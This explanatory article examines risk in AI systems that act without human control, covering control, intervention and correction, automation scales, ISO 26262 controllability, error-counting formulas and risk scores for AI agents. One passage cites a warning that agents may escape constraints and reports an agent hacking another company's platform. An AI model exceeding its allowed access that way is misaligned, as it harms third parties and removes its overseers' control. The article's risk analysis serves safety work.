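# Risk sources in AI systems that act without human control, intervention or correction

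## What does it mean for an AI system to act without human control?

An AI system acts without human control when it makes a decision and carries it out without a person approving the decision beforehand, being able to stop it, or being able to correct it. Government agencies, banks and employers use such systems to decide about benefits, credit and jobs. Other systems steer vehicles and run machinery, and AI agents carry out tasks by operating other software. Human control matters because people catch mistakes that could otherwise cause harm. Most systems have some human involvement, but they can have one kind and lack another, and engineers, lawyers and computer scientists use the same few terms for different combinations.

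### Control, intervention and correction

A benefits agency might run a program every night that compares what claimants have declared with payroll records. When the program finds a claimant whose figures disagree, it suspends the payment due that day without any official seeing the case.

Control is the power to set or approve what a system does before it takes effect. The agency has some control because officials chose the rule that a mismatch above a certain sum leads to a suspension, but it doesn't control individual cases because nobody reviews them before the payments stop. Intervention is the power to stop or change a system while it runs. If the system runs overnight, the agency has this power only if an operator on duty can halt the run. Correction is the power to undo or repair the result afterwards. The agency has this power if the claimant can appeal and an official can restore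 the payment and send the arrears.

An organisation can lose one of these powers and keep the others. If an operator is on duty but nobody approves the suspensions, the agency can halt a bad run, so it has intervention without control. If officials sign every suspension but have no procedure for reversing one, it has control without correction. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mention automated fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build strict limits into the program in advance and have control without intervention. A worker who can reach a robot arm's emergency stop can intervene, but nobody can undo a crushed hand afterwards.

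After reviewing how writers on management and on AI use the terms, Manheim and Homewood define control as operational work done in advance or in real time to prevent failures. Oversight comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, so it includes a claimant's appeal to a human reviewer. This distinction separates correction from approving and stopping, but it groups the latter two together, and the injector pump example shows why it is useful to distinguish them.

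Intervention also needs equipment. An official with full authority to halt the night run cannot usefully intervene without a switch that halts it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat intervention as a "transfer of control" from the system to a person or other outside agent. The published aims of ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) include having designers specify the exact points at which such a transfer must be possible, and keeping the time and resources it requires low enough for it to be usable. Both sides may be uncertain during the transfer.

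*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), known as J3016, strongly discourages loose use of the word "control" because its technical, legal and popular meanings differ. Saying that a driver "does not have control", for example, can wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. The same warning applies to AI systems other than cars.

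### Automated, autonomous, heteronomous

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines autonomy much more strictly than everyday speech, in which an autonomous system is one that works alone. In the standard, a system is automated if it "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under any of those constraints is heteronomous.

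The overnight program is fully automated, since it runs while everyone is asleep. But it cannot start checking tax returns as well, or switch from overpayments to another goal. Officials fixed its purpose and its field, so by these definitions it is heteronomous.

Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a study of AI in occupational safety, extend that verdict to every AI system of their day, however automated. They argue that even a machine-learning system, which works out its rules from data, does very little of the rule-making itself, because people choose the learning algorithm, the training data and the task. They also compare current systems with far more demanding ideas of autonomy. For Kant, autonomy was the capacity to act from objective morality and not from desire. Wallach and Allen, in their book *Moral Machines*, require a fully autonomous agent to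 form its own moral standards, and Steimers and Schneider find that AI systems only carry out moral choices their designers have already made.

The philosopher Gransche reaches the same conclusion in *Normgiving Technology?* from the history of the word "autonomous". Autonomous humans submit to laws that they give themselves. Engineers borrowed the word as a metaphor, but machines "cannot shed their heteronomy", or subjection to laws set by others. SAE International rejects the word for driving systems on similar grounds, because even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

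This seems right as an account of where a system's rules come from, but it is much weaker as an account of who can do anything about a particular decision. People picked the algorithm and the data before launch, but they may not be able to foresee, approve or stop what the system does at a given moment, and neither may anyone else. Steimers and Schneider warn that highly automated systems may behave unexpectedly and be hard to control. ISO/IEC describes heteronomous systems as ranging from those under direct control to those with no external control. The outside constraint also doesn't have to be a person. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a rule-based program can supervise an AI system too. So a system can be heteronomous and constantly supervised without any human taking part in its decisions.

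### What an AI agent is free to choose

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough to nearly include a good thermostat. Current usage is narrower but not settled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, and even the leading companies focus on different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Based on what these descriptions share, an AI agent is a system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps, and acts on outside systems through software tools.

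The lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide that freedom into goal autonomy, the power to decide what to aim at, and solution autonomy, the power to decide how to get there. The human user keeps the first, and the agent gets the second. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its overnight program, which could act in only one way, with an agent and tells it to cut overpayments by a tenth. To meet the goal the agency chose, the agent might decide to write to employers, reorder the officials' caseload, bring in another AI to scan bank records, or suspend several thousand payments at once.

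This fits the ISO/IEC vocabulary, in which an agent whose user sets the goal is heteronomous, not autonomous. But Reed and colleagues use "full autonomy" for any AI that makes and carries out decisions without human approval, and by that usage the overnight program is fully autonomous. Both descriptions are correct, because the first concerns who sets the purpose and the second concerns who approves the act. A reader who sees the word "autonomous" in a law, a standard or an advertisement has to work out which meaning applies.

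Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may escape constraints that hinder its goal, and cite a July 2026 press report about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform. Such an agent has not chosen a new goal, but it has left its intended domain of use without permission. The ISO/IEC test covers modifying the domain of use as well as the goal, but the definition leaves unclear whether leaving a domain counts as "modifying" it. Either way, such cases make it harder to claim without qualification that all AI systems are heteronomous.

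*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, which developers can choose, and agency as the capacity to form and carry out intentions. Software that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent that can use a browser and a payment account but asks its user before acting has low autonomy and high agency.

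### Four scales of automation

Several organisations and researchers have tried to grade how far a system acts without human control. ISO/IEC 22989 ranks systems of any kind by what an outside agent still has to do. SAE International grades driving features by who steers and brakes, who watches the road, and who takes over when something fails. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, grades "action autonomy", which is whether a person is involved when a system's output takes effect. Its levels correspond to the common terms human in the loop (a person approves each act), on the loop (a person watches and can veto) and out of the loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses a similar four-level scale and gives high-frequency trading and robot vacuum cleaners as examples of the top level. Feng and colleagues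 grade agents by the role left to the user.

| Scale | Steps, from most human involvement to least | Last step at which the design counts on someone else to act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No automation; assistance; partial automation; conditional automation; high automation; full automation. Autonomy lies beyond these. | High automation, for the parts of the mission that the system does not perform alone |
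| SAE International, J3016 | 0 no driving automation; 1 driver assistance; 2 partial; 3 conditional; 4 high; 5 full driving automation | Level 3: the user must take over on request |
| OECD, action autonomy | None: a person uses or ignores the output. Low: the system acts if a person agrees. Medium: it acts unless a person vetoes. High: it acts with no person involved. | Medium |
| Feng and colleagues | User as 1 operator; 2 collaborator; 3 consultant; 4 approver; 5 observer | Level 4: the user approves |

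An automation level's number is meaningful only if the reader knows which scale it comes from, so names are better than numbers for comparing levels across scales. Steimers and Schneider report that the ISO/IEC scale puts full automation at level 6, whereas SAE puts full driving automation at Level 5.

The scales also differ over who the other party is. ISO/IEC refers to an "external agent", which may be a machine. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user may be another AI agent, so one AI could act as the approver for another at Level 4 with no human involved. Only the SAE and OECD scales directly address human involvement.

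The details of a level can matter more than the level itself. At SAE Levels 1 to 3, the system must disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, so the user can still request a stop but the system controls when it happens. The scale for agents has a similar limit at Level 3, where the user acts as a consultant. In Feng and colleagues' example of a research task, a consultant can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way of taking over the work, whereas a collaborator can take over at any time and finish it by hand.

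Correction hardly appears on any of these scales. Almost the only example is that Feng's consultant can ask the agent to redo earlier work. The same overnight program would receive the same grade whether the agency running it heard appeals within a day or not at all, although the difference would matter to claimants.

### Levels belong to functions, not products

SAE International assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the vehicle. One of its examples is a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring, each at Level 1, and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature that works only on controlled-access motorways. The driver drives to the motorway and again after leaving it. In a traffic jam on the motorway, the system drives while the driver waits for a request to take over. Calling this a "Level 3 car" would misdescribe most of the journey. The benefits agency's program would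 also operate at different levels if it sent reminder letters unaided, suspended payments subject to a veto, and passed suspected fraud to an investigator.

The setting in which a driving feature operates matters as much as what the feature does. Driverless shuttles at Level 4 have run at airports for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically far more demanding, even though its level is lower. SAE therefore asks for a feature's level to be given with its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for), and warns that a higher level does not mean a better feature.

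What counts as part of a system is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can document it as one system with a human in the loop, or as an automated line plus a separate person who oversees it. Their choice may change whether the system counts as acting without human control, even though the factory operates in the same way.

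A level also records how the makers intend a system to be used, which may differ from how people use it. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level; the manufacturer assigns it from knowledge of the design. If a driver using a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still at Level 3 and the driver is still the designated "fallback-ready user", although nobody in the car could respond to a request to intervene. Conversely, a Level 4 feature on a test drive remains at Level 4 even while a test driver watches it and is ready to brake. In an office, an official who approves hundreds of suspensions without reading them is a human in the loop only on paper, a danger that Reed and colleagues call rubber-stamping. Analysts therefore need to examine how people use a system as well as the level given in its documentation.

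### Provider, deployer and affected person

An AI system usually involves two organisations, the provider that develops and supplies it and the deployer that puts it to use. Both terms come from Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act. In the benefits case, the provider might be a software company, and the deployer is the agency. A private individual who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*, which applies the Act's terms to 9,001 recorded AI incidents.

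The claimant is an affected person, not either of these. An affected person bears the effects of a system's decisions, whether or not they use the system or know it exists. Standards writers use the term "AI subject", but "affected person" is plainer. Earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues summarise found that the people harmed are often third parties, not the system's users.

Reed and colleagues use different terms from the Act. They call the Act's provider the "developer" and its deployer the "user". They reserve "deployer" for a firm between the two that adapts a general model to a particular use, because the Act's two terms tend to obscure such firms, which shape the risks. Their "recipient" is the person who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

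### Risk source, hazard, harm and risk

A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. The absence of effective human control is one, and poor training data is another. Neither necessarily causes harm by itself. For example, an unsupervised program that decides which payments to suspend would suspend only the right ones if it made no mistakes.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. On a factory floor, it may be a moving robot arm. At the agency, it is the program's power to cut off money that a household lives on. This hazard is present every night, even when nothing goes wrong.

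Safety standards have traditionally defined harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For systems that make decisions about people, the definition has to be broader, since a claimant who misses a rent payment or an applicant who loses a job because of a faulty score has suffered a real loss without physical injury.

Steimers and Schneider compare two standard definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for the safety standards for machinery and medical devices, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

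The choice between the two definitions affects how the overnight program is assessed. Under ISO 31000, the assessment depends on whose objectives the analyst writes down. If the agency lists lower spending but not fair treatment, a run that wrongly suspends five hundred payments could count as a good outcome. This can't happen under Guide 51, which starts from harm, but because that guide comes from physical safety, an analyst could easily overlook a missed rent payment. Steimers and Schneider adopt Guide 51 for the workplace but acknowledge that the broader definition is often useful from society's point of view.

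## How does missing human control enter a risk analysis?

When no person reviews a program's decisions, more of its mistakes affect people and those mistakes last longer, even though the program is no less accurate. The size of this effect depends on which mistakes a reviewer would have caught, so a risk analysis has to consider missing human control together with everything else that can go wrong.

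*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* bases its risk process for AI on the established ones for machinery (ISO 12100) and medical devices (ISO 14971). An organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with the risk it decided to accept. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it and assesses what remains. After release, it monitors the system in use. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 23894, has much the same steps, taken from ISO 31000.

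### Deciding what risk is acceptable

According to Steimers and Schneider, how much risk people will tolerate depends on the extent of the damage, the benefit, the costs, the side effects, how long the damage takes to appear, and whether people take the risk voluntarily. They think the acceptable level comes largely from a tacit social consensus, which can change quickly after an accident, as it did over nuclear power in Germany.

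The overnight benefits program does badly on voluntariness because claimants did not choose to have a program judge their cases and cannot take their claims to another agency. The program also mostly helps the agency, by saving staff time, while claimants bear the errors. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends consulting the people affected by automated decisions, including on where human oversight may be needed. An agency that sets its criteria without consulting claimants is likely to miss where they think oversight is needed.

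Engineers also use general rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), mentions two of them. One is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The other is GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which compares a new system with what it replaces. If a program replaces a team of officials, the fair comparison is with the whole earlier process, including the colleagues who caught each other's mistakes. Comparing the program's error rate with that of a single official would make the program look better than it is.

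### Finding the risk sources

Three documents that can serve as checklists for a risk analysis include missing human control under nearly the same name. It is "level of automation" in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894, "level of automation and control" in TR 5469, and "degree of automation and control" in Steimers and Schneider. The last two define it as the extent to which a system functions independently of human supervision and control, and both direct the analyst to consider responsiveness, the presence of a critic, and adaptability.

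Neither document explains responsiveness. In a risk analysis, it is presumably most useful to consider how quickly the system reacts when someone tries to stop or redirect it.

A critic is a person or technical device that checks or approves the system's decisions; TR 5469 calls it a "supervisor". The benefits agency could install a technical critic in the form of a second, very simple program that halts the run after a thousand payments have been suspended. TR 5469 cautions that a technical supervisor is not always possible, for example when the decisions are highly complex or the system has learned new behaviour. A human critic can cause problems too. In one of TR 5469's examples, a self-driving car is moving slowly because of black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is slow, and takes over.

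Adaptability is whether the system changes its own behaviour after release. A system that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the version its developers tested. TR 5469's example classification allows an AI component to learn during operation only if the component cannot affect the safety function.

TR 5469 treats human control as a functional safety factor. Steimers and Schneider group it with fairness and privacy under ethics, apart from the factors they say directly influence safety, although their own text warns that high automation can endanger reliability and safety. If an organisation follows this grouping and assigns ethics and safety to different teams, the safety engineers may never consider who can stop the machine.

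A checklist can also encourage an analyst to write "high automation" on one line, rate it, and move on. It is better to ask, for each hazard, what a person would have done about it. In 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a study of a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts went through every command that the system or the driver could give and asked what would happen if it came too late, too early, too strongly or not at all. One dangerous case came from a safety feature that switches lane centring off at the lower automation levels when the driver stops paying attention. If the driver still isn't paying attention when this happens, neither the driver nor the system is steering.

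### Credit for the person who steps in

Missing human control affects the analysis step most clearly. In the ISO 12100 method for machinery, risk depends partly on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A worker who can see a slow press closing can pull a hand away, so the analyst may rate the press as less risky than a fast one.

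ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, turns this credit into a rating called controllability. Analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable.

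The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Events below A need only ordinary quality management. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for reading the standard's table, which is to add the three numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

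Suppose lane centring fails at motorway speed. The crash could kill, so severity is S3, and cars spend much of their time at such speeds, so exposure is E4. If the driver can simply steer back (C1), the three numbers add up to 8, which gives level B. If the situation is only normally controllable (C2), the level is C. If the driver can do hardly anything, or there is no driver (C3), it is D. The car, the road and the fault are the same in all three cases, but the manufacturer has to meet stricter requirements as it becomes less able to count on the driver.

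NHTSA's analysts rated the hazard of a partly automated car drifting out of its lane because of too little steering at B for an attentive driver and at D for one who had stopped watching the road. They included the inattentive driver because of several reports that people had misused such systems. They cite one study in which a distracted driver took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that it takes about ten seconds for the driver's attention to return to the road. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 280 metres in ten seconds.

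But the analysts rated another hazard, the system actively steering the car out of its lane, at D whether or not the driver was attentive. In the standard's table, only C3 can produce a D, so they must have judged that even an attentive driver could not reliably prevent that crash. Removing the driver therefore did not change the rating, because missing human control adds risk only where a person could have done something.

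### Vehicles without a driver

NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at the highest automation levels. Some vehicles at these levels have no steering wheel or pedals, so the analysts chose C3, the most cautious controllability rating. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, C3 can generally be expected from Level 3 upwards, since the person in the car may be blind or have no driver training.

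Giving every event C3 is cautious, but it means that a driverless lorry that can bring itself safely to the roadside gets the same rating as one that can't. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two additional measures in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup mechanism and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm, rated from T0 (a seamless backup) to T3 (no workable backup). Predictability is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to react.

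The proposed scheme also distinguishes between the backup a vehicle is designed to have and the one it can achieve in a given place. A lorry designed to pull over onto the hard shoulder might be in class T1. Where parked vehicles block the shoulder, it may only be able to stop in its lane, which is closer to T2. Under the proposal, if the designed and achievable backups differ by one class, the manufacturer should qualify its claim, test further, or restrict where the lorry may drive. If they differ by two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions. The thresholds between the classes still need calibrating for each type of vehicle and setting.

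Shinde and colleagues say controllability depends on the driver's reactions. NHTSA reproduces a broader definition that refers to "the persons involved", who may include passengers and people near the vehicle. Under that definition, a pedestrian who jumps out of the way contributes to controllability, so a driverless car can still have some. Predictability makes this contribution measurable, but it also shifts some of the work of avoiding harm onto people who never agreed to do it.

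### Counting the errors that nobody catches

Controllability classes were made for crashes that take seconds. For a program that makes many decisions about people, it is more useful to count the wrong decisions that nobody puts right in time:

Wrong decisions left standing = N × e × (1 − q × d × t)

Here N is the number of decisions in a year and e is the share that are wrong. q is the share of decisions that reviewers check, d is the share of errors they notice in those decisions, and t is the share of the noticed errors that they notice early enough to prevent the harm. The invented numbers below assume that the benefits program makes 200,000 decisions a year and that 2% of them, or 4,000, are wrong.

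| Invented arrangement | q | d | t | Wrong decisions left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials review every case carefully | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1,840 |
| Officials review every case hurriedly | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3,280 |
| Officials carefully review a random tenth | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3,784 |
| Nobody reviews anything | 0 | – | – | 4,000 |

The three reviewing terms multiply, so one low term keeps the product low even when the others are high. Hurried officials who look at every case still leave 82% of the errors uncorrected. The first two arrangements would look identical on an organisation chart, since both have a human in the loop for every decision. How many errors real reviewers notice has to be measured in experiments.

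The formula also gives the error rate the program would need to make up for having no reviewers. It would have to cut its rate from 2% to 0.92% to leave the same 1,840 wrong decisions as the careful officials, but only to 1.64% to match the hurried ones. An agency might achieve the second rate, so removing reviewers doesn't necessarily increase the number of errors that people suffer.

The formula simplifies by assuming that wrong decisions are as likely to be reviewed as right ones. If officials reviewed a tenth of the cases but chose them well enough to include half the errors, q should be 0.5, and 2,920 errors would remain instead of 3,784. The formula also leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they overturn correct decisions, as the driver on black ice did.

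### The same average can hide a different risk

Suppose the program makes no scattered errors, but each year there is a 2% chance that a single flaw, such as a corrupted payroll file, makes all 200,000 decisions wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions is again 4,000 a year (2% of 200,000). An analysis that only multiplied probability by size would treat the two programs as equally risky.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, illustrate this common way of measuring risk with volcanoes. A huge but very unlikely eruption may count as a lower risk than a moderate but much more likely one. The method ranks risks only when their products of probability and severity differ, so it gives no reason to prefer either of the two programs, whose products are equal.

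A program that makes 4,000 mistaken suspensions every year and one with a 2% yearly chance of making 200,000 at once have the same expected number of errors, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. An appeals office might cope with 4,000 errors spread over a year but not with 200,000 at once, so each error in the second case would probably take longer to repair and do more damage. Past experience is also a poor guide to a rare flaw. The second program has about a 90% chance of running for five years without failing, and its managers might conclude that it was safe.

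Human control matters much more for a single flaw that makes every decision wrong than for scattered mistakes. Hurried reviewers who notice only a fifth of errors make little difference to scattered mistakes. But if every decision is wrong, they have about a 99% chance of noticing at least one error in the first twenty cases, and somebody can then stop the run. Without reviewers, the run continues to the end. This calculation assumes that each case gives the reviewers an independent chance to notice an error. If they check the decisions against the same corrupted payroll file, they could read all 200,000 and find nothing wrong.

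An analysis should therefore report the worst plausible year as well as the average, and should ask separately who could stop a common fault.

### Scores for AI agents

Organisations that run many AI agents often want a quick way to sort them by risk. Two papers from July 2026 offer scoring schemes that take missing human control into account.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed theirs for banks. Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy (A) from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score (T) adds up the software tools that an agent can use, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible acts such as executing a trade, with a maximum of 20. The risk score is:

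R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into the top tier, and those below 15.2 go into the bottom tier. An agent that executes trades, with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, gets 35.2. A log indexer with sixty read-only tools gets 9.2 because the scheme caps the contribution from tools. A simple sum would wrongly put it near the top of the list.

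However, the scheme counts the missing human twice, in both the impact and autonomy scores. An impact of 10 means direct access to trading or credit systems with no human confirmation, while an impact of 5 means recommendations to a human decision-maker. If a bank added a person to approve each of its credit agent's actions, the impact would fall from 10 to about 5 and the autonomy from 5 to 1. Their product would fall from 50 to 5, moving the agent from the top tier to the bottom one. Yet in the invented benefits example, hurried officials who approved every case removed only 18% of the errors.

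Multiplying impact by autonomy is itself questionable because both are ranks. An autonomy of 4 is more than an autonomy of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. An agent with impact 10 and autonomy 2 scores 20, while one with impact 6 and autonomy 3 scores 18, so the first looks riskier. If the same five autonomy levels were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the scores would be 10 and 12, and the second would look riskier. The order changes only because the numbering starts at a different point, so the product isn't a measurement of risk.

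The same objection doesn't apply to adding the ranks in ISO 26262, where the sum is only a way of remembering a table. Experts agreed on a level for each combination of ranks, and the result is a set of requirements, not a quantity. Adding ranks can also make sense if the probability changes by roughly the same factor with each step on a scale, since it then corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. The autonomy scale for bank agents has no such basis.

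Narayanan and Nagaraj also state that adding tools can never by itself raise an agent's tier, but they prove only that it can't take an agent out of the bottom tier. An agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 11 gets 28.4, which is in the middle tier. Adding two more read-only tools for internal data raises this to 28.8, which is in the top tier.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and average the scores instead of multiplying them. However, a single 3, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. They argue that no number of harmless features should offset one dangerous feature. The framework rates autonomy and reversibility separately, so unlike most automation scales, it covers whether anyone can undo an action as well as whether anyone is watching it.

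The average has no effect on the tier, which is always the agent's highest rating. Any 3 makes the agent high-risk, any 2 makes it at least medium-risk, and an agent with neither has scored 1 throughout. This rule is easy to explain and hard to cheat, but it separates agents poorly. For example, an advisory system that handles regulated data and leaves every decision to a person gets the same tier as an autonomous vehicle.

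Ratings also depend heavily on who gives them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their own examples, they give agents that execute purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, which their table defines as "read-only or advisory". The same table gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and that rating would have moved these agents from medium to high risk.

Such scores can still help an organisation decide which agents to examine first, but they are a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping fixed rules for limits that nobody may cross, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the organisation without explicit approval. A score can then determine whether an action the rules permit needs an extra approval or more detailed logging.

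### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Zanotti and colleagues suggest another approach, from the study of natural disasters. They divide risk into hazard, exposure (the people and things that could come to harm) and vulnerability (how badly the harm would affect them). There is a risk only if all three are present. They think that probability and severity alone give too little help in finding ways to reduce risk, but they do not offer this division as a new definition of it.

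Separating risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability shows differences that a single score would hide. A recommendation system on a popular website poses a small hazard to each user but has very high exposure. A social robot in a care home has low exposure and usually makes only social mistakes, but its users are vulnerable. For a diagnostic system that misses a cancer, the problem is mainly the hazard.

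Missing human control can affect hazard, exposure and vulnerability. When an agency's AI system suspends benefits, for example, missing human control increases the hazard because more wrong suspensions take effect. It can increase exposure because the agency can process more cases than its officials could read. It also increases vulnerability if a claimant with no savings has nobody to call. Some disaster researchers add a fourth component, capacity, which is the resources a community has to manage a disaster. In this example, capacity includes officials who can stop the suspensions and restore payments.

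The agency can also address each component with different measures. It could stop the program from suspending payments on weak evidence, which reduces the hazard. It could start with one district, which reduces exposure, though Zanotti and colleagues point out that some risks appear only when a system is in wide use. Or it could exempt households that depend entirely on the payment, which reduces vulnerability. Dividing risk into components makes clear that someone has to weigh a small harm to many people against a large harm to a few, but it doesn't provide a way to do so.

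### Treating the risk and accepting what remains

Evaluation compares the analysed risk with the acceptance criteria. Steimers and Schneider note that organisations often ask a third party for an independent opinion at this stage. That opinion matters more when nobody will review individual decisions later, because this may be the last time anyone outside the project looks at how the system decides.

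If a risk is too high, safety standards prescribe an inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. This information only helps if a user reads the warning and can act on it. An unattended program has no such user, so the design and the guards have to provide all the risk reduction.

Steimers and Schneider give an example of safer design in which engineers allow a robot arm to grip only certain workpieces, which they can describe completely. The arm then doesn't need a supervisor to identify people for it. If the engineers instead prohibited it from reaching for humans, it would have to recognise people in every posture and kind of clothing. The benefits agency could similarly restrict its program to suspending payments only for a short list of precisely defined mismatches.

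Another common safeguard is to have the system refer uncertain cases to a person. If nobody is there to answer, the system needs a safe state to wait in. A robot arm can stop moving. For a benefits program, the safe state is probably to keep paying, but an engineer who thinks of "off" as safe might have it stop payments. The system may also fail to detect that it is uncertain. Steimers and Schneider explain that one usual measure of confidence, the distance of a case from the boundary between two categories, is unreliable where training data were sparse. The system can therefore assign high confidence to a wrong answer in an unfamiliar case and not refer it to a person.

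After treatment, the organisation estimates the remaining risk and checks whether the measures have created new risks, as the self-disengaging lane centring did. It then weighs what is left against the benefits. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts". Calculations can inform that judgement, but a person has to make it and answer for the result.

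When an organisation accepts a risk, it should record what it assumed about people. Suppose the agency accepted 1,840 wrong decisions a year on the assumption that officials would review cases carefully. If it later halves the reviewing staff and the remaining officials start to hurry, the figure could rise to 3,280. A procedure that requires a new risk assessment only when the software changes would miss this increase.

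### Monitoring the system in use

Makers of medical devices have to follow reports of incidents after a product goes on sale, and Steimers and Schneider adopt the same step for AI. When a system runs unattended, this monitoring also has to show how often it makes errors, because there are no reviewers to provide that evidence as they catch them. Otherwise, the error rate in the risk formula is a guess based on tests before launch.

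An agency can recover that evidence with regular audits. If the error rate were 2% and officials thoroughly checked 2,000 randomly chosen cases out of 200,000, they would find about 40 errors. The audit would correct very few of the year's mistakes, but it would show whether the rate was rising. Its accuracy depends on how many errors the auditors notice. If they noticed 60%, they would find about 24 and report a rate of 1.2%.

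ISO/IEC 23894 describes ongoing risk management as particularly important for AI because some systems keep learning and adapting. Even a system that doesn't learn may change without its deployer's knowledge. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that the provider of a language model can update it at any time, so an agent that passed its tests yesterday may be running on a different model today. They propose software that detects such changes, suspends the agent, and blocks every other agent that relies on its output. In their simulation of 17 bank agents, when the trading agent failed, the software blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running.

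Automatic monitoring of this kind can act faster than any official, but it needs careful adjustment. In the same simulation, a common method of setting the alarm threshold caused about 90% of the healthy top-tier agents to be flagged for human review. A bank that had removed its reviewers because the agents seemed to need little supervision would have nobody to look at those alarms. If it had kept a few reviewers, they would soon learn to ignore alarms.

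## How does the intended use shape the analysis?

A risk analysis starts from what a system is for, because the same software can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The use determines whom the system can harm, how badly and how quickly, and whether anyone can undo what it has done. For example, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* notes that software that analyses job applications must meet different requirements from software that inspects car bodies for defects. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, argue that risk arises when somebody uses an AI system to answer a particular question or make a particular decision, and is not a property of the system itself.

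### Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and operating limits

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the setting and conditions the provider has in mind. The provider's own materials, including instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales talk, establish this purpose, so a company can widen it without changing the software. Suppose a manual restricts a program to summarising medical notes, but the brochure shows it recommending doses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider could not rely on the manual, because a written exclusion doesn't count if the overall presentation promotes the excluded use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

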